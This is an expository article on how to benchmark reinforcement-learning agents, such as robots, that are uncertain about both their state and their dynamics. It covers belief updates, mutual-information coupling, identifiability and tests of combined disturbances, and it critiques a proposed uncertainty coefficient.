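# Benchmarks for agents that are unsure of both their state and their dynamics

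## The two kinds of uncertainty and the problem of having both

An agent, such as a robot or a control program, faces compound uncertainty when it is unsure of both the current state and how its actions change that state. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (Banerjee and Goan, 2026) illustrates this with a four-legged robot on wheels that is driving to a goal when one wheel comes loose. The controller gets no signal of the fault, but the robot drifts off its planned path and its position readings stop matching its predictions. The controller may have the robot's position wrong, or the wheel may no longer turn commands into the usual motion. The controller could detect the fault if it knew the robot's exact position, and could easily work out the position if it knew exactly how the wheel was behaving, but it knows neither.

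An agent has state uncertainty when partial or noisy observations leave it unsure of its own condition or that of its surroundings. It has dynamics uncertainty when it is unsure how its actions will change that condition, which can depend on friction, load, delay or a fault. Either can occur alone. A robot with a dirty camera and sound wheels has only state uncertainty, while a robot with perfect positioning and a loose wheel has only dynamics uncertainty. Banerjee and Goan expect the two to occur together well beyond robotics. In intensive care, a patient's vital signs may fall because the infection is advancing or because the treatment does not work on that patient, and the monitors may show the same decline either way. Benchmarks, the shared tasks researchers use to compare agents, mostly vary either what the agent can see or how its world behaves, so few can show the effect of combining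 the two.

### States, observations and beliefs

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The state, s, is everything about the present that affects what happens next. For a robot finding its way around, *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) uses the current position as the state, since the next position usually depends on that and not on the route so far. An action, a, is something the agent can do, in this case a command to the wheels. The dynamics determine how a state and an action lead to the next state. They are usually random, so T(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward, R(s, a), scores each step, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

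Adding a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, gives a Markov decision process, or MDP. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

An MDP assumes that the agent sees the state. Most robots only get an observation, o, such as a camera image or a range reading, which depends on the state but doesn't uniquely identify it. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers this case by adding a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence.

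One observation settles little, so an agent in a POMDP may need its whole history to act well. It can compress that history into a belief, b(s), which assigns a probability to each possible state. After every action and observation, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives the next belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief to predict where the robot should be now. Multiplying by O then shifts probability toward the states that make the actual observation likely. The sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

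Because the formula contains T, tracking a belief this way and planning with it both rely on known dynamics, as Nguyen, Katt and colleagues (2023) explain in *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*. A robot with a loose wheel that still uses the T of a healthy robot will move its belief to the wrong place at every step, possibly with great confidence.

### When the dynamics are unknown too

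Let θ stand for the numbers that fix the dynamics in a given environment, and write T(s, a, s′; θ) to show the dependence. The Bayes-adaptive POMDP, which Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau (2007), in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, introduced, treats those numbers as one more hidden thing. The hidden quantity becomes the pair (s, θ), and the agent keeps a single joint belief b(s, θ) over such pairs. When θ stays constant, the update hardly changes:

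b′(s′, θ) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′; θ) b(s, θ)

In effect, the agent keeps one copy of the state belief for each value of θ. It advances each copy using the dynamics for that θ, then uses the observation to reweight the copies, giving more probability to values of θ under which the observation was more likely.

In the original version, θ is the entire table of transition probabilities, together with a similar table for the sensors, and the agent learns it by counting how often action a in state s led to s′. Counting is trivial when the states are visible, but when they are hidden the agent cannot tell which count to raise, so the counts become hidden as well. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) explain in their survey, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, that a fully observed run leaves the agent with exactly one table of counts, while under partial observation the number of possible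 tables grows exponentially with the length of the run. The tables are also large. By the formula in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018), a toy problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 observations needs 4,000 counts. Ross and colleagues concede in the 2011 paper that their exact algorithms are intractable for all practical purposes.

Approximation helps a good deal. Nguyen and colleagues represent the joint belief by a set of samples, each a guess at both the state and the dynamics. They draw a sample, simulate the robot's latest action under it, and keep the result only if the simulated observation matches the real one, repeating this until the set is full again. On a physical robot working alongside people whose behaviour was unknown, the method came close to optimal performance after a few episodes. However, the robot only had to learn about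 the human, because the researchers treated its internal state as visible and its mechanics as known from a simulator, an assumption that fails if a wheel is loose.

### One update by hand

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a robot is either in the centre or on the left of a corridor, and one of its wheels is either sound or loose. The robot starts on the left with probability 0.2, and the wheel is loose with probability 0.1, independently of position. When the robot drives forward, it keeps its lane if the wheel is sound. If the wheel is loose, a robot in the centre drifts to the left with probability 0.5, and a robot already on the left stays there. The position sensor is right 80% of the time. The robot drives forward, and the sensor then reads "left".

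The robot can end up in the pair "on the left, wheel loose" either because it was already on the left (0.02) or because it drifted over from the centre (0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04), so the forecast for that pair is 0.06. The reading "left" has probability 0.8 there, which gives 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048. The same steps give 0.144 for each of the two pairs with a sound wheel and 0.008 for "in the centre, wheel loose". Dividing each of the four numbers by their total, 0.344, gives the new belief.

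| Belief before → after | Wheel sound | Wheel loose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in the centre | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.02 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| Robot on the left | 0.18 → 0.42 | 0.02 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.56 |
| Total | 0.90 → 0.84 | 0.10 → 0.16 | 1 |

One reading has changed the belief about position a great deal and the belief about the wheel only a little, and it has made the two dependent on each other. Before the step, learning whether the wheel was loose would have left the position probability at 0.2. Afterwards, the probability that the robot is on the left would be 0.86 if a mechanic reported that the wheel is loose, and 0.50 if the mechanic reported that it is sound. Learning the robot's exact position would likewise change the probability of a loose wheel, to 0.25 if the robot is on the left and to about 0.05 if it is in the centre. This dependence within the joint belief is coupling,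 and Banerjee and Goan propose a coefficient for it.

Both simpler problems are special cases of the table. If θ is known, one column disappears and the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP. For example, if the wheel is known to be sound, the same reading raises the probability of "left" from 0.20 to 0.50, and the agent has nothing else to learn.

If the agent observes s exactly, it only has to update its belief about θ, and the problem is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Lee, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty*, handle it by listing candidate values of θ and multiplying the weight of each by the probability it gave to the observed transition. Banerjee and Goan describe the same case as meta-learning, or training an agent across many environments so that it adjusts quickly to a new one. In the corridor, seeing the agent drift once from the centre to the left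 would prove the wheel loose, since a sound wheel never drifts. With the noisy sensor, a reading of "left" raised the probability of a loose wheel from 0.10 to only 0.16. Observing the state poorly slows learning about the dynamics, and the effect is large in this example.

### Adapting through memory and adapting through weights

An agent adapts when it changes its behaviour during deployment in response to experience. An agent built on a neural network can do this in two quite different ways.

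An agent can keep its weights fixed and adapt through its memory. Lee and colleagues train a policy in simulation on many sampled values of θ and feed it the state together with the current belief. After training, the policy stays fixed and only the belief changes. They point out that a policy that reacts to a belief is equivalent to one with a memory of past observations. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) uses no explicit belief. Its agents use a recurrent network to compress the latest 32 steps of observations and actions into an internal summary, and they do no further learning at test time.

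The other way is to change the weights. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, each guess at the unknown dynamics is a set of neural-network weights. After each real observation, the system updates these weights with a step of gradient descent, the same procedure used to train a network. A planner then chooses actions with the updated model.

Benchmark results depend heavily on what an agent retains from one episode to the next. Jeen and colleagues start every sequence with an empty memory, so an agent like theirs would have to rediscover a loose wheel each time. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately carry what the robot has learned about the dynamics into the next episode. Over twenty episodes with the same fault, the two designs face different tasks, and an average score would hide the difference unless the tester states what each agent may carry over.

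### Is θ only more hidden state?

A theorist may object that none of this is new, since POMDPs already handle hidden state and θ can be treated as part of that state. The literature supports this. Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Continuous POMDPs with Application to Robot Navigation*, state that their extended model is a POMDP with a known model, so the usual equations for belief and planning apply directly. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes the same approach when states are visible, turning a Bayes-adaptive MDP into a POMDP by adding the unknown parameters to the state. Jeen and colleagues make the related practical point that a network with memory can in principle cope with both hidden states and hidden dynamics.

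The objection is mathematically correct. Banerjee and Goan build on the same formulation, and their remark that the two uncertainties multiply rather than add is a figure of speech. Whether the two together reduce performance by more than the sum of their separate effects is an empirical question, which they address with an experiment on a simulated two-legged walker. But treating θ as part of the state hides some real differences between the two kinds of uncertainty.

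One difference between the state and the dynamics parameter θ is that θ persists. A robot's position changes from second to second, and a clear view of a landmark can remove the accumulated error in its position estimate. An error in the estimate of θ affects every forecast until the agent corrects it, while a correct estimate stays useful for as long as the fault lasts. This affects how much effort the agent should put into learning θ.

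The prior is a bigger difficulty, because the reduction to a POMDP works only if someone supplies the starting probabilities for θ. For position this is easy, since a robot usually starts from a known spot. For the dynamics, Ross and colleagues suggest in the 2011 paper that designers use the accuracy figures that manufacturers publish for sensors and actuators. Those figures describe working parts, and hardly any data sheet gives the probability that a wheel will come loose. The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce, as they are just after a fault. Ross and colleagues also warn that a poor prior makes learning much slower, and that the agent is guaranteed to reach the truth only if the prior gives some probability to models near it. In the corridor example, if the loose wheel starts with a probability of zero, its column stays at zero and the robot attributes every unexpected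 observation to its position. Even a generous prior does not guarantee that the agent learns the truth, since Katt and colleagues note that its belief about the model may fail to converge.

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024) observes that most earlier work on POMDPs assumes a fully specified environment. Researchers also test hidden states and hidden dynamics separately. Jeen and colleagues review them under separate headings and run separate experiments on them, all with simulated walking and running bodies. In one set, they add noise to the observations or blank them out with probability 0.2. In five of six cases, the standard agent without memory scored less than half as much as an agent that could see the full state. In the other set, they train agents on bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then test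 them at the usual values and at double those values. At the usual values, the agent without memory matched the fully informed one in two of three environments. These results don't show how an agent would perform with blanked-out observations and doubled mass at the same time.

Banerjee and Goan acknowledge that several existing suites can switch on both kinds of disturbance, but complain that none measures what the combination adds, so they propose a new benchmark, POMDP-Robust-Gym. Its scenarios would be deliberately ambiguous, with observations that fit several incompatible explanations. The evaluator would have access to the ground truth, but the agent would not. Agents would be scored on timely information gathering as well as reward.

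## When errors about the state and errors about the dynamics cannot be told apart

A test that sets out to confuse an agent about its state and its dynamics at once needs a way to measure the confusion. In the corridor example, a single reading made the beliefs about position and wheel dependent on each other. Mutual information, a standard quantity from information theory, gives the strength of that dependence, and coupling will mean this number from here on:

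I(s; θ) = Σ b(s, θ) ln [b(s, θ) / (b(s) b(θ))]

The sum runs over every pair of state and dynamics, and b(s) and b(θ) are the totals in the margins of the table. If the state and the dynamics are independent, every ratio equals 1 and the mutual information is zero. Otherwise it is positive. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

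An equivalent form uses entropy, H, which measures how uncertain a distribution is:

I(s; θ) = H(s) + H(θ) − H(s, θ)

An agent can be very unsure of both its state and its dynamics while its belief hardly couples the two. Before the corridor robot moved, it had 0.72 bits of uncertainty about its position, 0.47 bits about its wheel, and no coupling between them. After the reading, it had 0.99 bits about its position, 0.64 bits about its wheel, and 0.06 bits of coupling.

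### Coupling without much uncertainty

Continuous quantities show the difference more sharply. Suppose a robot on a line starts at x₀, and a command u moves it by θu, so that x₁ = x₀ + θu. Its beliefs about x₀ and θ are independent bell curves (Gaussians) with standard deviations σx and σθ. After the move, the squared correlation between x₁ and θ is ρ² = u²σθ² / (σx² + u²σθ²). The mutual information of two jointly Gaussian variables is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which gives

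I(x₁; θ) = ½ ln(1 + u²σθ²/σx²)

With σx = 0.1 metres, σθ = 0.2 metres per unit of command and u = 1, the coupling is ½ ln 5, or 0.80 nats. This means that if the robot learned its exact position after the move, the standard deviation of θ would shrink by a factor of √5, from 0.2 to 0.09. Before the robot moves, u is zero and so is the coupling.

Multiplying both standard deviations by ten leaves the coupling at 0.80 nats, although the typical position error after the move grows from 22 centimetres to more than 2 metres. Reducing σx alone to 0.01 raises the coupling to 3.0 nats, even though the robot now knows more. A robot that knows precisely where it started can attribute almost any later surprise to θ, so it can learn a lot about its wheels from one good position reading. High coupling can therefore be useful if the robot is going to get such a reading.

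### A robot that senses only its distance

Sometimes an agent can never separate its uncertainty about the state from its uncertainty about the dynamics, and even this can be harmless. Suppose a robot on a line can sense its distance from a target but not which side it is on, and its wheels may be wired in reverse. All four combinations of side and wiring are equally likely at first. The robot commands one small step to the right and checks its distance.

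| Effect of "drive right" | Wired correctly | Wired in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Robot left of the target | Distance shrinks | Distance grows |
| Robot right of the target | Distance grows | Distance shrinks |

If the distance shrinks, two combinations of side and wiring remain, each with probability one half. The robot still has one bit of uncertainty about its side and one bit about its wiring, but the joint entropy has fallen from two bits to one. The coupling has therefore risen from zero to one bit, the maximum for two yes-or-no questions. Further driving cannot distinguish the two remaining combinations, because they are mirror images and will produce the same distance readings.

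Yet the robot can do its job perfectly. It knows that "drive right" brings it closer, so it repeats the command until the distance reaches zero. The task depends only on the product of side and wiring, which the robot learned from the step.

Now suppose the robot has to leave a parcel one metre to the right of the target. It can drive to the target as before, but the correct command for the last metre depends only on the wiring, so it will deliver to the wrong side half the time. Its coupling is zero when it chooses that command, because at distance zero it knows exactly where it is, and its belief about the wiring cannot vary with a state that is already certain.

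So coupling is harmful only when the right action depends on s or θ separately, and a benchmark that reports coupling without accounting for the task would rank these two situations in the wrong order. Coupling can also help in the parcel task, because if the robot could find out which side it was on at any point away from the target, it would learn its wiring at the same time.

### The Compound Uncertainty Coefficient

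Banerjee and Goan define their Compound Uncertainty Coefficient, κ, as this mutual information, and propose that an agent monitor it while operating. The agent would pursue its task as usual when κ is below a lower threshold, and prioritize gathering information when κ is above an upper one. Calculating κ exactly requires the full joint belief, which is intractable for something like a walking robot, so they approximate it with the sum κ ≈ σθ + σs.

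The first term, σθ, comes from prediction errors. Five small neural networks learn from 300 steps of undisturbed walking to predict how the robot's observation will change, and the researchers then freeze them. During a test, σθ is the amount by which the networks' error exceeds its normal level, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second term is σs = m + d(1 + m), where m is the fraction of the observation the tester hides and d is 0.3 for each time step of delay in the robot's actions, up to a maximum of 1.

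On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, Banerjee and Goan report that this sum averaged 0.036 in the clean condition, 0.089 with masked sensors, 0.332 with delayed actions and 0.496 with both. They take the increase across these conditions as confirmation that the proxy works.

It doesn't measure coupling, though. They start from the entropy formula above, drop H(s, θ) because it cannot be negative, and treat the remaining sum as an upper bound. But H(s, θ) is the only term that depends on how s and θ vary together, and no sum of their separate uncertainties can detect dependence. For the distance-only robot, H(s) + H(θ) is two bits both before and after the step, while the coupling goes from zero to its maximum.

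The bound itself also fails for continuous quantities, because the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. A Gaussian has entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²), which is negative when σ is less than about 0.24. In the example with x₁ and θ, the two entropies are −0.08 and −0.19 nats, so their sum, the supposed upper bound on the coupling, is −0.27, while the true coupling is 0.80. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres would raise the sum to about 8.9 without changing the coupling. This problem can arise in the paper's own setting, because its appendix assumes Gaussian beliefs.

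The same appendix also contains a smaller error. It gives the gap between the bound and the true value as H(s|θ), the uncertainty about the state that would remain if the dynamics were known. By the entropy formula, the gap is H(s, θ). H(s|θ) is the gap for a tighter bound, I ≤ H(s). According to the main text, the bound tightens when coupling is high, but according to the appendix, the gap persists. In the Gaussian example, the joint entropy is the same before and after the move, so the gap stays constant as coupling rises from zero to 0.80.

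A more basic problem with the data is that a one-step delay adds 0.3 to σs by definition, whatever the robot does. A two-step delay would add 0.6, which is more than the reported average for the delay condition, so the delay must have been one step. Hiding one of the 17 numbers in Walker2D's standard observation adds 0.059, and hiding two would exceed the masked average. With a one-step delay and one hidden number, the four averages split as follows.

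| Condition | Reported κ | Part set by the tester | Part measured by the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.036 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Masked sensor | 0.089 | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| Delayed actions | 0.332 | 0.300 | 0.032 |
| Both | 0.496 | 0.376 | 0.120 |

Banerjee and Goan's highest value in the combined condition, 1.376, supports this reading, since it equals 0.376 plus the maximum σθ of 1. The tester's settings alone produce the rising order. An agent in the field could not calculate these values either, because a robot that knew its actions were arriving one step late would already have solved much of its dynamics problem. The formula also counts the delay as state uncertainty, although a delay changes how actions take effect.

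### Does only the ordering matter?

Banerjee and Goan anticipate part of this criticism. They concede that the proxy always overestimates coupling, but argue that an agent only needs it to rank situations correctly. They say that as coupling rises, both entropies rise, and so does their sum.

That is sometimes true, as it was in the corridor, but the examples above include three exceptions. The distance-only robot's coupling rose while both entropies stayed the same. Scaling up both standard deviations raised the entropies without changing the coupling. Shrinking σx raised the coupling but reduced the uncertainty about position.

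The measured part of κ, σθ, may still be useful as an alarm for unfamiliar motion. It was three to four times as high in the combined condition as in any other, so the motion there was unfamiliar to the networks. But the robot also fell in that condition, and networks trained on 300 steps of steady walking would predict a fall badly whatever caused it. Banerjee and Goan report that the spikes came before the losses of forward speed in one representative run, and they present κ as a candidate warning signal that still needs validation at scale. A simple check would be to push over an undisturbed walker. A spike there would show that κ responds to falling itself.

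The thresholds have the same weakness. Banerjee and Goan set the lower one at 0.2, just above the 95th percentile of the clean condition. They set the upper one at 0.5, which they describe as lying in a natural gap between 0.332 and 0.496, but it is above both values. The combined condition's average is therefore too low for the regime it is supposed to exemplify. They also chose both thresholds after looking at the runs they use to validate them.

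It is better to compute the coupling itself from an approximate joint belief. The controller in *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* already keeps a single Gaussian over the state and the unknown parameters, with covariance matrix Σ. The coupling is then ½ ln(det Σₛ det Σθ / det Σ), where Σₛ and Σθ are the blocks for the state and the parameters. For the robot with σx = 0.1, this gives ½ ln(0.002/0.0004), the same 0.80 nats as before.

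Banerjee and Goan rightly object that filters of this kind merge distinct hypotheses into one average. A Gaussian belief for the distance-only robot would be centred on the target, a position that the robot's distance measurements rule out. A belief made of samples avoids this problem and is practical for a benchmark, because the tester can calculate coupling after the run instead of in real time.

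### Identifiability

The mirror-image robots are an example of what statisticians and control engineers call unidentifiability. *Think before you fit* (2025) gives the usual definition, that a model is identifiable if different parameter values always lead to different probability distributions over the observations. If two values lead to the same distribution, no amount of data can tell them apart. The corresponding property for states is observability. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (Villaverde, 2018) treats both properties together by regarding each parameter as a state that never changes, just as the Bayes-adaptive models treat θ as hidden state.

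One of Villaverde's medical examples resembles the loose wheel. In a model of blood sugar, a doctor can measure glucose and the mass of insulin-producing cells, but not insulin. One unknown parameter governs how fast the cells secrete insulin, and another governs how strongly insulin lowers glucose. Doubling the first and halving the second leaves both measured curves unchanged. The data therefore determine only the product of the two parameters, and because the doctor can't tell which pair of values is right, the doctor can't infer the insulin level either. Measuring either parameter directly would determine the other parameter and the insulin level.

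But the state can still be observable when a parameter is unidentifiable. Suppose the secretion rate is known and we replace a different parameter with the sum of two new ones. The data can never separate those two, but the insulin level remains observable because they affect it only through their sum.

Borgqvist, Browning and colleagues (2026) give a general account of such cases in *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries*. They look for transformations that change states and parameters together while leaving every output unchanged at every moment. In the glucose model, one such transformation doubles the secretion rate and the insulin level and halves the sensitivity. The paper proves that the identifiable parameter combinations and the observable states correspond to the quantities that all such transformations leave unchanged.

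The distance-only robot has a similar symmetry, because swapping both its side and its wiring changes nothing it can sense. Their theory doesn't cover this swap, however, since the swap is a discrete jump and the theory covers only smooth transformations. The same limit affects the standard test of observability, which checks whether a small change in any state or parameter would show up in the outputs or their rates of change. Villaverde warns that a model can pass this test and still have distant states that look identical. The distance-only robot would pass, since a small error in its position or wheel response would show up in its distance readings, so a benchmark designer who relied on the test would miss the robot's mirror image.

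Villaverde also distinguishes structural unidentifiability, which follows from the equations, from practical unidentifiability, which comes from poor or scarce data. Better data can resolve practical unidentifiability, but structural unidentifiability requires a new measurement or a change to the model, because sampling more often or for longer does not help. On a benchmark, a longer memory might let an agent compensate for a noisy sensor, but no amount of memory would help the robot that measures only distance.

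### Persistent excitation

Whether data can identify a parameter also depends on what the agent does. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) illustrates this with two systems that respond differently to changes but settle at the same level under a constant input. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one system's next output is 0.5y + u and the other's is 0.8y + 0.4u, where y is the current output and u is the input. Under a constant u = 1, both settle at 2, and their outputs are identical from then on. If the controller switches u to 0, the first system's output drops to 1 at the next step and the second's drops to 1.6.

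An input that keeps revealing such differences is persistently exciting. In the definition that Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Composite Learning Adaptive Control without Excitation Condition*, use, φ(t) is the known quantity that multiplies the unknown parameters in the system's equation. It is persistently exciting if there are positive constants τ and ρ such that, at every time t,

∫ φφᵀ over the window from t − τ to t ≥ ρI

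where I is here the identity matrix. In words, during every window of length τ the system's motion has to exercise every direction in parameter space by at least a fixed amount. The textbook gives a handy rule for linear systems: a single sine wave is enough to identify two parameters, and n parameters need about n/2 sine waves of different frequencies. It also notes the practical difficulty that engineers often have to identify a system while it is in normal use, so the extra input must be very small and noise makes up much of the signal.

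Ordinary driving can easily fail to calibrate a wheeled robot. Ćaran, Milić and colleagues (2026), in *Observability Analysis and Online Calibration of Visual-Inertial-Wheel Odometry for 4WIS4WID Mobile Robots*, studied a real robot whose four wheels steer and drive independently. Its motion depends on sixteen parameters: four wheel radii, eight coordinates for the wheels' positions and four steering offsets. While the robot moves without turning, no sensor reading depends on the wheel positions. If it holds its steering constant, two of the four parameters for each wheel cannot be determined, however fast or far it drives. Ćaran and colleagues point out that people would most naturally choose straight lines and steady circles for calibration.

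Errors in these numbers can spread to the position estimate. In simulation, the researchers started the filter with slightly wrong values, such as wheel radii off by 1% and wheel positions off by a centimetre, along with errors in sensor mounting and timing. When the filter kept these values fixed, 5 of 20 runs diverged. When it corrected them during a varied drive, it was about as accurate as when it started with the right values. On the physical robot, correcting the values while driving reduced the position error from 34 to 21 centimetres.

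No motion can reveal three combinations of the sixteen numbers. These combinations correspond to the choice of origin and axes for the robot's own coordinate frame, and errors in them are harmless because a matching change in the assumed mounting of the motion sensor cancels them. This is a real-hardware version of the distance-only robot's first task. The numbers hidden by constant steering do matter, because they affect the motion as soon as the robot steers differently.

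Shen and colleagues base a control method on this distinction. They split the error in the estimated parameters into a part that the motion so far has excited and a part that has had no effect on it. Their controller drives the state and the excited part to zero and leaves the other part unchanged, without requiring an excitation condition. They note that adaptive control can tolerate an error that system identification cannot. However, the result assumes that the controller observes the state, and an error that has been harmless so far may become harmful when the task changes, as in the parcel example.

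### Building an ambiguous scenario

Banerjee and Goan propose a benchmark that creates ambiguous scenarios by pairing hidden sensors with changed dynamics, aiming to maximise κ. With their proxy, a tester could reach a high score just by hiding more sensors and lengthening the delay, without creating a second explanation. Even if the tester used the true mutual information, the harmless version of the distance-only robot would still qualify.

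Research on fault diagnosis offers a better method. In *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025) run a separate filter for each possible fault, each predicting the next sensor reading. Their diagnosability measure, λ, is the average squared difference between the predictions of the true hypothesis and its closest rival, scaled by the rival filter's expected uncertainty. If λ is zero under given commands, at least one false hypothesis predicts the same readings as the true one, and passive observation under those commands will never rule it out.

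In their simplest example, a vehicle moves in two directions and its second actuator may be working at half strength. If the vehicle is steered only in the first direction, λ stays at 0, even though each version of the vehicle is fully observable and controllable by itself. A command u₂ in the second direction makes the two predictions differ by 0.5u₂ at the next step. If the expected standard deviation of the readings is 0.2, a command of 0.2 gives a scaled gap of 0.25, while a command of 1 gives 6.25.

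Kong and colleagues want λ to be high, but a benchmark designer can use both low and high values. λ should be close to zero under the behaviour that the task normally calls for, so that the scenario is ambiguous. It should be large under some other permitted behaviour, because otherwise no agent can do better than guess. For systems with bounded noise, *Set-based state estimation and fault diagnosis of linear discrete-time descriptor systems* (2020) defines the stricter idea of a separating input, a sequence of commands under which the possible outputs of the candidate models do not overlap. The rival explanations must also call for different actions, as the example of the distance-only robot shows.

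In Kong and colleagues' setup, the hypotheses differ only in their dynamics, and every filter starts from the same uncertain state. To test compound uncertainty, the tester would have to list pairs of state and dynamics instead, such as "left of the target, wired correctly" and "right of the target, wired in reverse", and run a filter for each pair.

Adding a wall ten metres to the right of the target and a bumper to the robot makes the parcel task a usable scenario. A robot that drives to the target and guesses the last metre leaves λ at zero and succeeds half the time. If it instead drives ten metres from the target in either direction, it learns both which side it is on and how it is wired from whether it hits the wall. It then delivers the parcel correctly every time, after driving 19 or 21 metres instead of one. The tester can move the wall to change how far the robot must drive to be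 certain.

Banerjee and Goan's own suggestion, hidden joint sensors with delayed actuation, would have to pass the same check. They do not show that its readings fit more than one explanation. They explain that they give their networks the robot's acceleration as an input because a one-step delay flips its sign. This suggests that the delay leaves a detectable trace. The measured part of κ was no higher in the delay condition than in the clean one, so their networks did not detect the trace on average, but a better filter might.

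All of this depends on the tester's list of explanations. Kong and colleagues caution that ordinary Bayesian updating can put high confidence in a listed fault when the real one is not listed. Their method therefore tests each hypothesis against the readings and can conclude that none fits. A benchmark that scores an agent on which explanation it favours should accept "none of these" as an answer when the tester has planted a fault that is not on the list.

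## Whether two disturbances together do more harm than expected

Coupling describes an agent's belief, which a tester often cannot see, but performance is easier to observe. If a robot copes with masked sensors and with altered dynamics separately, the tester can apply both and see whether it does worse than those two results suggest. This takes a two-by-two design, with the robot tested under neither disturbance, each one alone, and both together. Interaction is the difference between the loss under both disturbances and the loss predicted from the other three conditions.

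*TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) used this design on a simulated robot arm that has to grasp and lift a cube. It added noise to the arm's joint readings and the cube's measured position, doubled the cube's mass, or did both. Over 1,000 episodes per condition, an ordinary trained controller succeeded 100% of the time with neither disturbance, 63.8% with noise, 72.4% with the heavier cube and 44.6% with both.

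### What counts as expected

Let P₀ be the success rate in the clean condition, P₁ and P₂ the rates under each disturbance alone, and P₁₂ the rate under both. Two predictions are common:

Addition: P₁₂ = P₁ + P₂ − P₀

Multiplication: P₁₂ = P₁ × P₂ / P₀

Addition subtracts both losses from the clean success rate. Multiplication assumes that each disturbance preserves the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. For the robot arm, addition predicts a success rate of 36.2% and multiplication predicts 46.2%. The actual rate was 44.6%, which is 8.4 points above the additive prediction and 1.6 points below the multiplicative one. The 1.6-point gap is within sampling error. Kumar and colleagues also tested four modified controllers, such as one that always weakens the arm's movements. For all five controllers, the actual rate was within about 2 points of what multiplication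 predicts and never below what addition predicts.

Some researchers use a third yardstick, success under the harder of the two disturbances alone. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) varies seven factors, such as lighting, table texture and camera position, in simulated manipulation tasks. In 16 of 21 pairs, success under both changes was within 6% of success under the harder one, and the paper concludes that most pairs have no compounding effect. By this yardstick, the robot arm's two disturbances compound badly, because its 44.6% success under both is 30% below the 63.8% it achieved with noise alone. Depending on the yardstick, the same four numbers show less harm than expected, about as much as expected, or far more.

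Each yardstick corresponds to an assumption about which episodes fail. Suppose the robot always succeeds without disturbances, each disturbance alone makes it fail from 20% of its starting positions, and the combination causes no new failures. If both disturbances defeat the same starting positions, the robot succeeds 80% of the time under both, the same rate as under the harder disturbance alone. If the two sets of failures are independent, it succeeds 64% of the time, as multiplication predicts. If the sets do not overlap, it succeeds 60% of the time, as addition predicts.

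A success rate below the additive prediction is therefore the strongest evidence of the three. If outcomes are repeatable and starting positions that fail in the clean condition also fail in the others, such a rate means that the agent succeeds from some positions under each disturbance alone but fails from them under both. A rate between the additive and multiplicative predictions may only mean that the two disturbances tend to cause failures in different episodes. The gap between these predictions is (P₀ − P₁)(P₀ − P₂)/P₀, so it hardly matters when the losses are small. With a clean rate of 100%, the predictions differ by 0.25 points if each disturbance alone causes a loss of 5 points, and by 25 points if each causes a loss of 50.

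For reward totals, the multiplicative prediction also depends on the scale's zero point, which is often arbitrary. If an agent scores 1,000 in the clean condition and 810 and 730 under the two disturbances separately, multiplying the fractions of reward it keeps predicts a score of 591 under both together. With a fixed bonus of 1,000 points in every episode, the same method predicts 1,566, or 566 after subtracting the bonus. Adding the two losses predicts 540 in both cases, once the bonus is subtracted.

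### The Walker2D study

Banerjee and Goan take the expected harm from two disturbances to be the sum of the losses each causes alone. They trained a recurrent policy, meaning one with memory, for 8 million steps in the ordinary Walker2D environment using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then tested it with masked sensors, such as hidden joint angles, and with changed dynamics, such as delayed actions or a heavier torso. Across 120 configurations, they counted the cases in which the combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by more than 5% of baseline performance.

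About 13% of the configurations exceeded that threshold. In the worst one, the excess was 52% of baseline. In the case that Banerjee and Goan single out, masking sensors reduced performance by 19%, changing the dynamics reduced it by 27%, and doing both reduced it by 77%. Adding the separate losses predicts a loss of 46%, and multiplying the remaining performance predicts 1 − 0.81 × 0.73, or 41%, so the combined loss is larger than expected under either method.

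In the illustrated run, which combines masked sensors with delayed actions, the reported p-value for the interaction is below 10⁻⁴. It stays below 0.012 when multiplied by 120 to correct for picking one configuration out of 120, so chance is a poor explanation of the collapse, at least for this agent. An agent trained from a different random start might fail in other configurations.

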